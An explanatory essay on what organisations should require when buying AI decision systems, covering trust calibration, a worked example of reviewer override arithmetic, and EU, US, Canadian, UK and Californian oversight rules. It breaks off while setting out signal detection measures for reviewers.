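# What organisations should require when they buy and run AI decision systems: trust, disagreement and learning

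## What organisations buy, and why accuracy alone does not settle the purchase

An AI decision system is software that scores or ranks individual cases, or recommends or makes decisions about them, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether an applicant gets a loan, or whether a benefit claim needs a second look. The buyer is the organisation that purchases and uses the system (the European Union's AI Act calls it a deployer). The vendor is the company that supplies the system, whether or not that company also built the underlying model. Often there is also a reviewer, a person who sees the system's output and can accept, change or reject it.

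In medicine, a system might read breast scans and mark the suspicious ones, while a radiologist reads the same scans and decides which patients to call back. In welfare, a system might score each new claim for the likelihood of an error, and a caseworker then pays the claim, refuses it or asks for more papers. Offices now also use agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and use other software along the way. An accounts department might have an agent compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note, pay those that match and leave the rest for a clerk. Unlike the radiologist, who sees every case, the clerk sees only the invoices the agent has left unpaid, so a person may never see an invoice that the agent wrongly pays.

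*Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, from the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, describes automated decision systems as tools that aid or replace official judgments. A tool meant to aid judgment can replace it in practice. For example, a caseworker who has four minutes per claim and follows the score every time is no longer making the decision. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on federal AI purchases, classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is the primary basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for instance, someone's credit, employment, access to government services or life. A system can meet that definition even if a person signs every decision.

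Buyers can most easily get one figure for an AI decision system, its accuracy, which is the share of test cases it got right. That figure measures the software working alone, but the buyer will use it with its own staff, on its own cases, perhaps for years.

### The stages of a purchase

A purchase of this kind passes through the definition of the need, the tender, the acceptance test, operation, updates and exit. The IEEE standard for government purchases, published in May 2025, divides the process a little differently, and its stages include problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation and contract negotiation (IEEE, 2025). When the project began in 2021, IEEE SA had planned a single stage for the critical evaluation of solutions. Evaluating the vendor separately from the product seems sensible, since a vendor with excellent references can still deliver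 a system that does badly on the buyer's cases.

*Defining the need.* OMB has agencies bring together people from acquisition, IT, law, privacy and other fields to draw up a first list of risks and judge whether the use is likely to be high-impact. This is also the natural time to set the oversight policy, which specifies which cases a person reviews, when, and with what power to change the result. If the buyer waits until after the contract is awarded, the design of the screens and the staffing plan may already have determined the policy.

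In a tender, the buyer publishes its requirements and vendors bid. OMB strongly encourages agencies to describe the outcomes they want and tie payment to measured performance, but it warns them to check that the measures track the agency's mission. For example, if the contract pays only for the system's accuracy, the vendor has no reason to care how well caseworkers perform when using it.

The *acceptance test* is the test that the system must pass before the buyer accepts delivery or puts it into use. OMB wants testing even earlier, before the contract is awarded, as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that they define themselves, that the vendor cannot see, and that resemble live cases as closely as possible. A vendor who knows the test cases can tune the product to them, and a product that does well on tidy cases may do badly on the buyer's messier ones.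 These are good rules, but they cover the offered system and not the people who will use it. OMB addresses users later, when it suggests contract terms for collecting their feedback.

*Operation.* The contract must let the agency evaluate performance regularly, and OMB gives quarterly or biannual checks as examples. A more specific rule for language models took effect on 19 October 2026, in a new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause requires vendors to supply "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If a system works through intermediate steps, as an agent does, vendors must also make a summary of the recorded steps available, but they need not explain the model's internal reasoning. The clause expressly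 covers AI tools for documents and office productivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, so it can apply to ordinary clerical work.

A vendor may change a system after the buyer has tested it. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet the performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor return to the old version if it fails them. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists notices of model changes among the GSA requirements and notes that contractors stay responsible even for a model they do not control. An update can also make reviewers' knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong out of date, because they learnt it from the old version.

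OMB advises agencies to set in advance the conditions under which they would stop using a system, and to secure the transfer of data, models and knowledge so that changing vendor stays affordable. A buyer can stop using a system only if someone can still do the work, and staff who have relied on it for years may lose the ability to do the task unaided (deskilling).

### Trust, reliance and calibration

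Research on how people use fallible machines is older than current AI, and much of it comes from cockpits, ships and factories. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how people come to trust decision aids. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes her as saying that the human supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust". She meant that supervisors must match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly.

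Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person actually does with the output. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, the person's confidence in their own skill and the effort of using the machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller, for example, but not have time to engage it. Earlier writers had defined trust as a belief, an intention or a state of being at risk. Lee and See argued that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour.

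The distinction matters in practice because trust and reliance can change separately. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies, found that after people had seen a system make errors, their reliance on it fell less than the trust they reported. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to errors, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. Even so, it is enough to make a staff survey about trust a poor substitute for a record of what staff do.

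Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how likely the system is to be right. People who trust a system too much tend to over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust tends to lead to under-reliance, where people reject the system when it is right, as paper mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

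Trust that matches a system's accuracy only on average is not enough. If a system is right in 85 cases out of 100 and a reviewer trusts it to exactly that degree in every case, the reviewer's trust is correct on average but doesn't help find the 15 errors. This trust lacks two qualities that Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. Cancro and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of calibration, which is deciding case by case whether to trust a recommendation. This is the sense that matters to a reviewer deciding an individual case. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and found that it is frequently confused with appropriate reliance.

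Engineers also use the word calibration for models, which can cause confusion. Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output. A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it attaches 80 per cent, it is right on about 80 per cent. Checking this requires only the confidence figures and the outcomes, whereas the calibration of a person's trust is a fact about the person. Either can be good while the other is bad, since a reviewer may ignore an excellent confidence figure, or may have learnt from experience to discount a misleading one. Good calibration in the engineer's sense can also be useless to the reviewer. The system above could attach 85 per cent to every output and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help the reviewer tell which outputs were wrong.

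It helps to ask a vendor what "confidence" means in its product. Cancro and colleagues found that one research team used the word for a system's past performance and another used it for how closely the present case resembles the training data. They also explain why accuracy on the test set is not enough to judge an individual case. A reviewer who knows that a system scored 99 per cent in testing still does not know whether the case in hand is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether it even resembles the test cases.

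Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It is only one cause of over-reliance, since even a careful reviewer who follows a mostly reliable system will sometimes follow it into an error. Complementarity means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. This requires the person to follow the system where its judgement is likely to be better than theirs and overrule it where it is not. To show the harm of relying too little on a system, Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate that judges would have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9 per cent, with no rise in crime, had they followed a system's predictions of who would fail to appear. To show the harm of relying too much, they cite a Patriot missile battery that shot down a Royal Air Force jet after the battery's operators trusted the targeting system. The detention figure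 deserves more caution than the loss of the jet because it concerns decisions that nobody made.

### A thousand cases

A small calculation shows how much depends on the person who reviews the system's answers. Suppose a caseworker and a system each answer yes or no on the same 1,000 claims, and the right answers later become known. The caseworker answers first, then sees the system's answer and may change their own.

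| Who is right | Cases | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | Agreement |
| Only the person | 100 | Disagreement |
| Only the system | 150 | Disagreement |
| Neither | 50 | Agreement |

Working alone, the caseworker gets 800 cases right and the system gets 850. Because there are only two possible answers, the two agree whenever both are wrong, so the 50 shared errors look the same to the caseworker as the 700 shared successes. If the caseworker leaves agreed answers as they are, working with the system can change the number of correct answers only in the 250 cases where they disagree.

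Let *s* be the share of the 100 cases on which the person rightly holds firm, and *r* the share of the 150 on which the person rightly switches. The pair then scores

700 + 100*s* + 150*r*.

A flawless reviewer would score 950. With *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, the score is 700 + 60 + 105 = 865. This is better than either the person or the system alone, so there is modest complementarity. If *s* falls to 0.3 and *r* stays the same, the score is 700 + 30 + 105 = 835. That is still 35 more than the person scores alone, so a vendor could truthfully report that the product improves staff decisions. But it is 15 less than the system would score without review.

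The two versions differ in how often the reviewer rightly overrides the system, where an override is a decision in which the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. Right overrides occur on 60 cases in the better version and 30 in the worse one. In both versions the reviewer wrongly overrides the system on 45 cases, the 30 per cent of the 150 on which they should have switched to its answer and did not. The pair beats the system alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which means 100*s* is larger than 150(1 − *r*). A buyer who keeps records can check this without any theory of trust, although researchers have more formal measures of reliance.

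What about a reviewer who cannot tell good output from bad? Such a person might follow the system in some fixed share *f* of the disagreements, regardless of the case. Then *r* = *f* and *s* = 1 − *f*, and the score becomes

700 + 100(1 − *f*) + 150*f* = 800 + 50*f*.

At *f* = 0 this is the person's own 800, and at *f* = 1 it is the system's 850, which is the maximum. If staff cannot tell when the system is right, telling them to trust it more or less only moves them along this line. The reviewer who scored 835 was on the line, because with *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.7 they switched on 70 per cent of disagreements whether the system was right or wrong. The reviewer who scored 865 switched less often, on 145 of the 250 disagreements, or 58 per cent. Blind switching at that rate would have produced 829 right answers, so the other 36 came from telling good output from bad.

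A reviewer with some skill in telling when the system is right may still do worse than the system alone. With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, the reviewer does better than blind switching but gets 840 decisions right, 10 fewer than the system. The system is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements, so a reviewer who keeps their own answer needs a reason strong enough to outweigh those odds.

An earlier version of this argument comes from the time of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) considers an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and a user who is right 60 per cent of the time without it. The paper's date is when it was posted online, and its references stop in the late 1980s. The user looks at the advice first, which leaves less time for the problem if they reject it, and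 they get only 40 per cent of those cases right. If the user accepts half the advice at random, they are right 55 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is worse than working without the aid. If they accept 70 per cent of the good advice and 30 per cent of the bad, the figure rises to 66 per cent, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid alone. In another case, the aid is right only 55 per cent of the time, but the user accepts 90 per cent of the good advice and 10 per cent of the bad. Together they are right 68 per cent of the time, more often than either alone.

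Lehner and colleagues concluded that a user who cannot tell good advice from bad should either always accept the aid's advice or always ignore it. They argued against assuming, without strong reasons, that people accept good advice more often than bad, because that would mean the weaker problem solver can judge the stronger one's answers before doing any work on the problem. This argument has less force in the thousand-case example, where the caseworker has already worked through the claim and may know something that is not in the data. The example is therefore more favourable to human review than many workplaces, where reviewers see the output before they have formed a view.

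Two systems with the same accuracy can also be worth different amounts to the same buyer. Imagine a rival product that also gets 850 cases right but makes mostly the same mistakes as the caseworker: both are right on 790, only the person on 10, only the system on 60, and neither on 140. The best possible reviewer could now get only 860 right. The reviewer who scored 865 with the first system would, with the same *s* and *r*, score 790 + 6 + 42 = 838, less than the 850 this system achieves alone. A buyer who compared only the vendors' accuracy figures would see no difference between the products. Lehner and colleagues suspected something similar of aids that imitate human experts, though the effect was usually small in the problems they explored.

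The arithmetic counts every error equally, although a missed tumour is not equivalent to a needless recall. It also ignores the cost of the reviewer's time. Finally, it treats *s* and *r* as fixed, but in practice they will depend on who the reviewers are, how many cases they face in an hour and what the screen shows them, and they may well change during the contract.

### What a buyer might ask for

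The system's value to the buyer therefore depends on how well the people who work with it can do three things. They need to tell when to trust it, which *s* and *r* measure. They need a way to settle disagreements with it. The reviewer can reconsider, for example, or the buyer can send disputed cases to another decision-maker. And they need to get better at using it over time, or at least keep the skill that earned them their 800.

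People disagree about what a buyer should require. One view is that someone must always be able to understand, override and stop the system. Another is that the buyer should test person and system together before signing, because only such a test can show whether the pair would score 865 or 835. A more sceptical view is that the system should decide alone where human review adds more errors than it removes. The last is that the institution should have to justify buying the system at all, and then answer for the decisions it makes with it.

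## The case for requiring a person who can understand, override and stop the system

Most current law on AI decision systems requires a person who can understand the system, override it and stop it. Three reasons support this requirement, and someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

A person can see facts that the system lacks. Suppose a scoring system treats two months without income as a sign of undeclared work, but a letter at the back of a claimant's file shows that she spent those months in hospital. Nobody entered the letter as data, so only the caseworker can take it into account. Cases like hers are among the 100 in the thousand-case example that only the person gets right. If nobody can change the system's answer, the organisation gets all 100 wrong.

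A person can also answer for a decision. When a system refuses a claim and nobody had the power to change the result, the vendor can blame how the buyer used the product, and the buyer can blame the product. An official who could have overridden the system can't shift the blame this way, and a court or a manager can ask what they knew and why they agreed. This works only if the official had a real chance to decide otherwise. Blaming a clerk who had four minutes and half the file would be unfair and do little to improve the next decision.

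The remaining reason is that an organisation may owe a human decision to the people affected by its decisions. Someone who loses a home or a job can reasonably want to put their case to a person who understands it and can act on it. This reason does not depend on accuracy, so a reader who finds it convincing could prefer the weaker reviewer in the thousand-case example to the system alone, despite the 15 extra errors. But those errors also affect people, some of whom would presumably have preferred a correct decision to a human one. The argument therefore seems stronger for reviews that affected people can request than for reviews that the organisation applies to everybody.

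These reasons lead to different requirements. To notice missing facts, a reviewer needs the whole file and time to read it. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision in order to answer for it. People who want a hearing must be able to reach the reviewer after the decision.

### What the EU AI Act asks of vendors and buyers

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide on public benefits. A buyer cannot avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

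Article 14 governs how vendors design these systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a vendor must supply the system in such a way that reviewers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
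- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The vendor can build the necessary measures into the product or identify measures for the buyer to carry out.

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may look. The article requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias, and a vendor could argue that an on-screen warning achieves this. The vendor does not have to show that the warning changes what reviewers do. The stop button may take more work than it seems to, because cutting an agent off partway through a task could leave the clerk with a worse problem. If the clerk presses the button halfway through a batch of invoices, a safe state would presumably mean that the agent completes or cancels the payment in progress and lists the suppliers it has already paid.

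For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14 bars the buyer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The benefit depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer just signs whatever the first has signed, the figure stays at 30 per cent. The actual figure will often lie in between, because the same blurred photograph can mislead both. Requiring both to confirm also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of them, the pair rejects 19 per cent.

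The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, someone can lose their liberty because of a false match, so the exception removes the extra protection from some of the people who need it most.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, buyers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Buyers must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities. They must also tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes or helps make decisions about them. The article leaves buyers free to organise their own resources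 for oversight, so they choose how many reviewers to assign and how many cases each one handles.

Buyers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Logs could help a buyer study overrides, but they may not record why a reviewer disagreed or whether the reviewer or the system was right. A lender may need more than a year to learn whether a borrower repaid. If it deletes the logs after six months, it can no longer compare them with the outcome.

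Some buyers will take on the vendor's duties too. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. A personnel department that builds such an agent from a general-purpose tool would have to satisfy Article 14 itself.

As of October 2026, none of these oversight duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording on who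 may exercise oversight, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers its vendor and buyers only once its design changes significantly. A single unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A private company could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 whose first copy went on sale in November 2027, and neither the company nor the vendor would have these duties unless the design had changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly. Products built on frequently updated language models may lose the exemption sooner, though it is not obvious which updates count as significant design changes.

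The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Vendors and buyers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will be stricter when it takes effect because it requires competence, but it covers only high-risk systems.

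More detail on oversight may come. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover classification only. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on the oversight articles. It has also asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), lists a draft on transparency and oversight, prEN 18229-3, as a project approved in March 2026. This draft standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it could still include a way of measuring reviewers' performance.

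### The seven practices in US memorandum M-25-21

The main rule for US federal agencies is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by OMB director Russell Vought that is usually called M-25-21. It uses the same category of high-impact AI as OMB's purchasing memorandum.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. A colleague who took no part in the development must then review the assessment. After deployment, agencies must monitor the system for changes and harmful effects. They must train and assess the people who operate it, and provide human oversight that suits the use. They must give people affected by the system's decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Where appropriate, they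 must also offer users and the public a way to give feedback.

The memorandum's requirement on operators comes closest to a test of the reviewer. Agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. But the memorandum does not specify what the assessment should measure. An agency could arguably comply by giving caseworkers a set of old claims, some with wrong scores, and counting how many of the wrong scores they notice, or by giving them a multiple-choice quiz on how the software works.

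M-25-21 also accepts that waiting for human approval can be impracticable and dangerous, because an automated safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. For example, a person might design and test the rule, then review each activation.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can, when possible, opt in or out. The agency must still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable.

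The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification, or state publicly that it has no active waivers.

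The public can learn little from these summaries about how well reviewers perform. Agencies must also publish compliance plans and, with some exceptions, a yearly inventory of their AI uses. However, Vought requires them only to document the seven practices and be ready to report on them to OMB, so they need not publish test results or operator assessments. For example, a citizen could learn that an agency had waived the appeals requirement for a system, but not how often reviewers catch errors in a system without a waiver. An agency could meet the April deadline without knowing how often its reviewers catch errors.

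The practices have nevertheless survived a change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-25-21 with the Biden administration memorandum it replaced. They found that the Trump administration gave less priority to bias and equity but kept much of the structure, including the duty to meet the minimum practices or stop using the system. The range of covered systems stayed largely the same, although the new memorandum dropped voting infrastructure and many educational uses from the list of uses presumed to need the practices. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum and so has a stake in its legacy, but readers can check the continuity by comparing the two texts.

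Friedler and Selbst also point out that simple software is not exempt. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, scores patients' risk with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than current AI. A buyer who thinks oversight rules apply only to advanced models could easily overlook a system like this.

### Canada, the UK, California and US defence

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019 and since amended, requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. Federal departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system on one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, and level IV covers decisions with very high and irreversible impact. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement,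 but at levels III and IV the process must include specific points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision.

Canada's training requirements also rise with a system's impact level. Staff who work with a level II system need documentation on its design and functions, and those at level III must also complete training courses. At level IV the courses recur, and the department needs a way to verify that staff have completed them, though this check need not test whether a reviewer can spot a wrong recommendation.

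The UK and California instead use human involvement to decide whether their rules on automated decisions apply at all, so an organisation that can show enough of it avoids them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended UK data protection law from February 2026 so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics), and it lets ministers add detail through regulations.

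California's regulations, which the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised in September 2025, are more specific. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A business can show human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

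Under the California conditions, the reviewer has to analyse the case, so even a senior and well-trained official who signs without looking does not count as human involvement. But because human involvement exempts a decision from the rules, organisations have a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. A lender that wrongly treats a clerk's signature as human involvement will not send applicants the notice required for automated decisions, and they may not realise that they have anything to challenge. Organisations gain less from overstating a reviewer's role under Article 26 or M-25-21, because a nominal reviewer does not exempt the system from those rules.

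Vought's memo M-25-21 excludes national security systems and refers to other policies for them, including the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive's January 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive also requires training, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and realistic testing of the weapon.

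### What the rules leave unmeasured

The six sets of rules have more to offer on the reviewer's authority than on the time available to use it.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Time to review | Training | Duty to measure whether reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | System's capacities and limits; means to interpret output | Disregard, override, reverse, stop | Not specified; "support" might cover it | Required | None |
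| M-25-21 | Able to interpret and act on output | Not itemised | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | Not specified | Periodic and specific to the system | None; agencies must assess operators but choose what to assess |
| Canada, levels III and IV | Able to review, explain and oversee the system | Documentation on design and functions | Person makes the final decision | Not specified | Courses, recurring at level IV | None |
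| UK, 2025 Act | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| California | Knows how to interpret and use output | Output and any other relevant information | Make or change the decision | Not specified; must be enough to analyse the case | Not specified | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators | Understandable interface; feedback on system status | Judgement over the use of force; switch functions off | Not specified | Required | None; realistic testing concerns the weapon |

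None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch the system's errors. Both reviewers in the thousand-case example could satisfy every rule that applied to them, although one does better than the system alone and the other does worse.

Lawmakers had some reason to leave the measure out. For many decisions, nobody learns the right answer. An employer, for example, rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A single pass mark would also make little sense for tasks as different as reading scans and screening CVs. But a rule could require organisations to measure and record the catch rate where outcomes are available, without setting a pass mark. The existing requirement to keep logs for six months is a similar duty.

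### A title without time or authority

Critics of human oversight rules object that someone can be a reviewer in name only. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight under Article 26. This is a practitioner's observation, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make. A chart shows who the reviewer is, but not how many cases they must finish in a day. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies, goes further and doubts that people can do what such policies expect of them.

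A caseworker who has four minutes per claim can get through 105 claims in a seven-hour day. If it takes 12 minutes to read the papers properly, they can check only 35. The department can triple its staff, have people review a third of the claims, or accept that caseworkers will sign off most claims without reading the papers properly. Choosing which claims to review may be sensible, but then the department should not describe the other 70 as reviewed.

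Authority can also exist only on paper. Suppose accepting the system's score takes one click, while overriding it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. The caseworker can override the score, but falls further behind each time. If managers also treat a high override rate as a sign of poor work, the caseworker's safest choice is to follow the score.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the newer definitions address this objection. California's conditions exclude a clerk who cannot change the result or who looks only at the score. The UK's test requires meaningful involvement, which a signature alone should not satisfy. In the EU, Article 26 requires authority and support as well as competence, so an organisational chart is poor evidence of compliance. An organisation with reviewers in name only would break these rules or fail to qualify for the exemption they provide,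 and the objection would then be about enforcement.

This reply is convincing on authority but less so on time. A Californian regulator could reasonably infer that nobody analyses a 30-page file in four minutes, and a European one could read "support" to include adequate staffing. But neither text gives a figure, and a dispute over 10 minutes would be much harder to settle than one over four. The buyer knows its own cases and can be more precise in its oversight policy. It can limit how many cases each reviewer handles per day, list the papers a reviewer must see, and make overriding no more work than accepting, perhaps by asking for a short reason in both cases.

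A reviewer with ample time and full authority may still accept a wrong score because it looks plausible. The buyer cannot infer from any definition of human involvement how often its own staff will do this, so it would have to test them with the system on its own cases.

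## The case for testing the person and the system together before purchase

An organisation that buys an AI decision system will use it with its own staff, so supporters of joint testing argue that the staff and the system should pass a test together before the buyer pays. Otherwise the buyer can comply with every oversight rule and still not know how often its reviewers catch the system's errors.

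Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, suggest that a slightly less accurate system might lead to better decisions if it helps people understand and trust it, but they have not measured this. A buyer who tests only the software won't find out whether it is true of the products on offer.

A buyer can test the person and the system together without assuming that a person should review every case. If the two together do worse than the system alone, the buyer can change the screen, the training or the oversight policy and test again, or consider whether the review is worth keeping.

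### The precedent in medical devices

An infusion pump may deliver the dose a nurse enters and still harm patients, because its keypad leads nurses to enter ten times the dose they intended. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the makers of many medical devices to test them with users before sale. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, describes a validation test in which people who represent the real users work with the final design under realistic conditions. Participants first get the same training as real users, then wait before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. They then carry out every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and afterwards ask the participants what went wrong.

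The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, a test with 15 participants has a 79 per cent chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵). That is good enough for finding faults in a design, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often they occur. If 3 of 15 participants make a mistake, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 48 per cent.

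For a caseworker, the critical task is noticing when a score is wrong. Even a good caseworker will sometimes miss a wrong score, so the buyer needs to know how often this happens as well as why. One precedent for measuring this is the reader study, which the FDA recommends for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Radiologists read scans with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares their results. But the manufacturer chooses the radiologists, so the results may not apply to a hospital whose own staff are less experienced or more rushed.

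### What to measure

The buyer should record each reviewer's own answer before the reviewer sees the system's. Otherwise, when a reviewer's final answer is right, the buyer can't tell whether the system persuaded them or they already knew it.

Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), use these first answers to define two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person rightly switched ÷ cases where only the system was right at first

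relative self-reliance = cases where the person rightly held firm ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

These are the *r* and *s* of the thousand-case example. A buyer needs both, since someone who always follows the system has a perfect *r* of 1 but an *s* of 0. Neither measure covers cases where the person and the system agree on a wrong answer. Nor do they show how many disagreements of each kind there are, so a buyer can't work out the pair's score from them alone. Tasks with more than two possible answers cause a further difficulty. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person may consult a system and then settle on an answer that neither gave at first.

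A low *s* can mean that a reviewer follows the system too often, or that they follow it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by comparing the reviewer with two ideal decision-makers who have the same information. The first is free to follow the system as often as is best. The second must follow it exactly as often as the reviewer does, but picks the cases as well as possible. The gap between the two ideal scores is the loss from mis-reliance, or following the system too often or too seldom. The rest of the reviewer's loss comes from failing to tell cases apart.

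The reviewer who scored 835 switched on 175 of the 250 disagreements. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal score is 950. An ideal reviewer who had to switch 175 times would do so on all 150 cases where the system is right and on 25 where it is wrong, and would score 925. Mis-reliance therefore accounts for 25 of the 115 lost cases, and failing to tell cases apart accounts for 90. This reviewer couldn't recover the 25 by switching less often, because they switch blindly and fewer switches would lower their score. If some files lack the decisive fact, the split changes and part of the loss is not the reviewer's fault.

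Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, gives a similar split without an ideal decision-maker. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish right output from wrong, from their general leaning towards accepting. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(1 − *s*)

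leaning *c* = −½ [*z*(*r*) + *z*(1 − *s*)]

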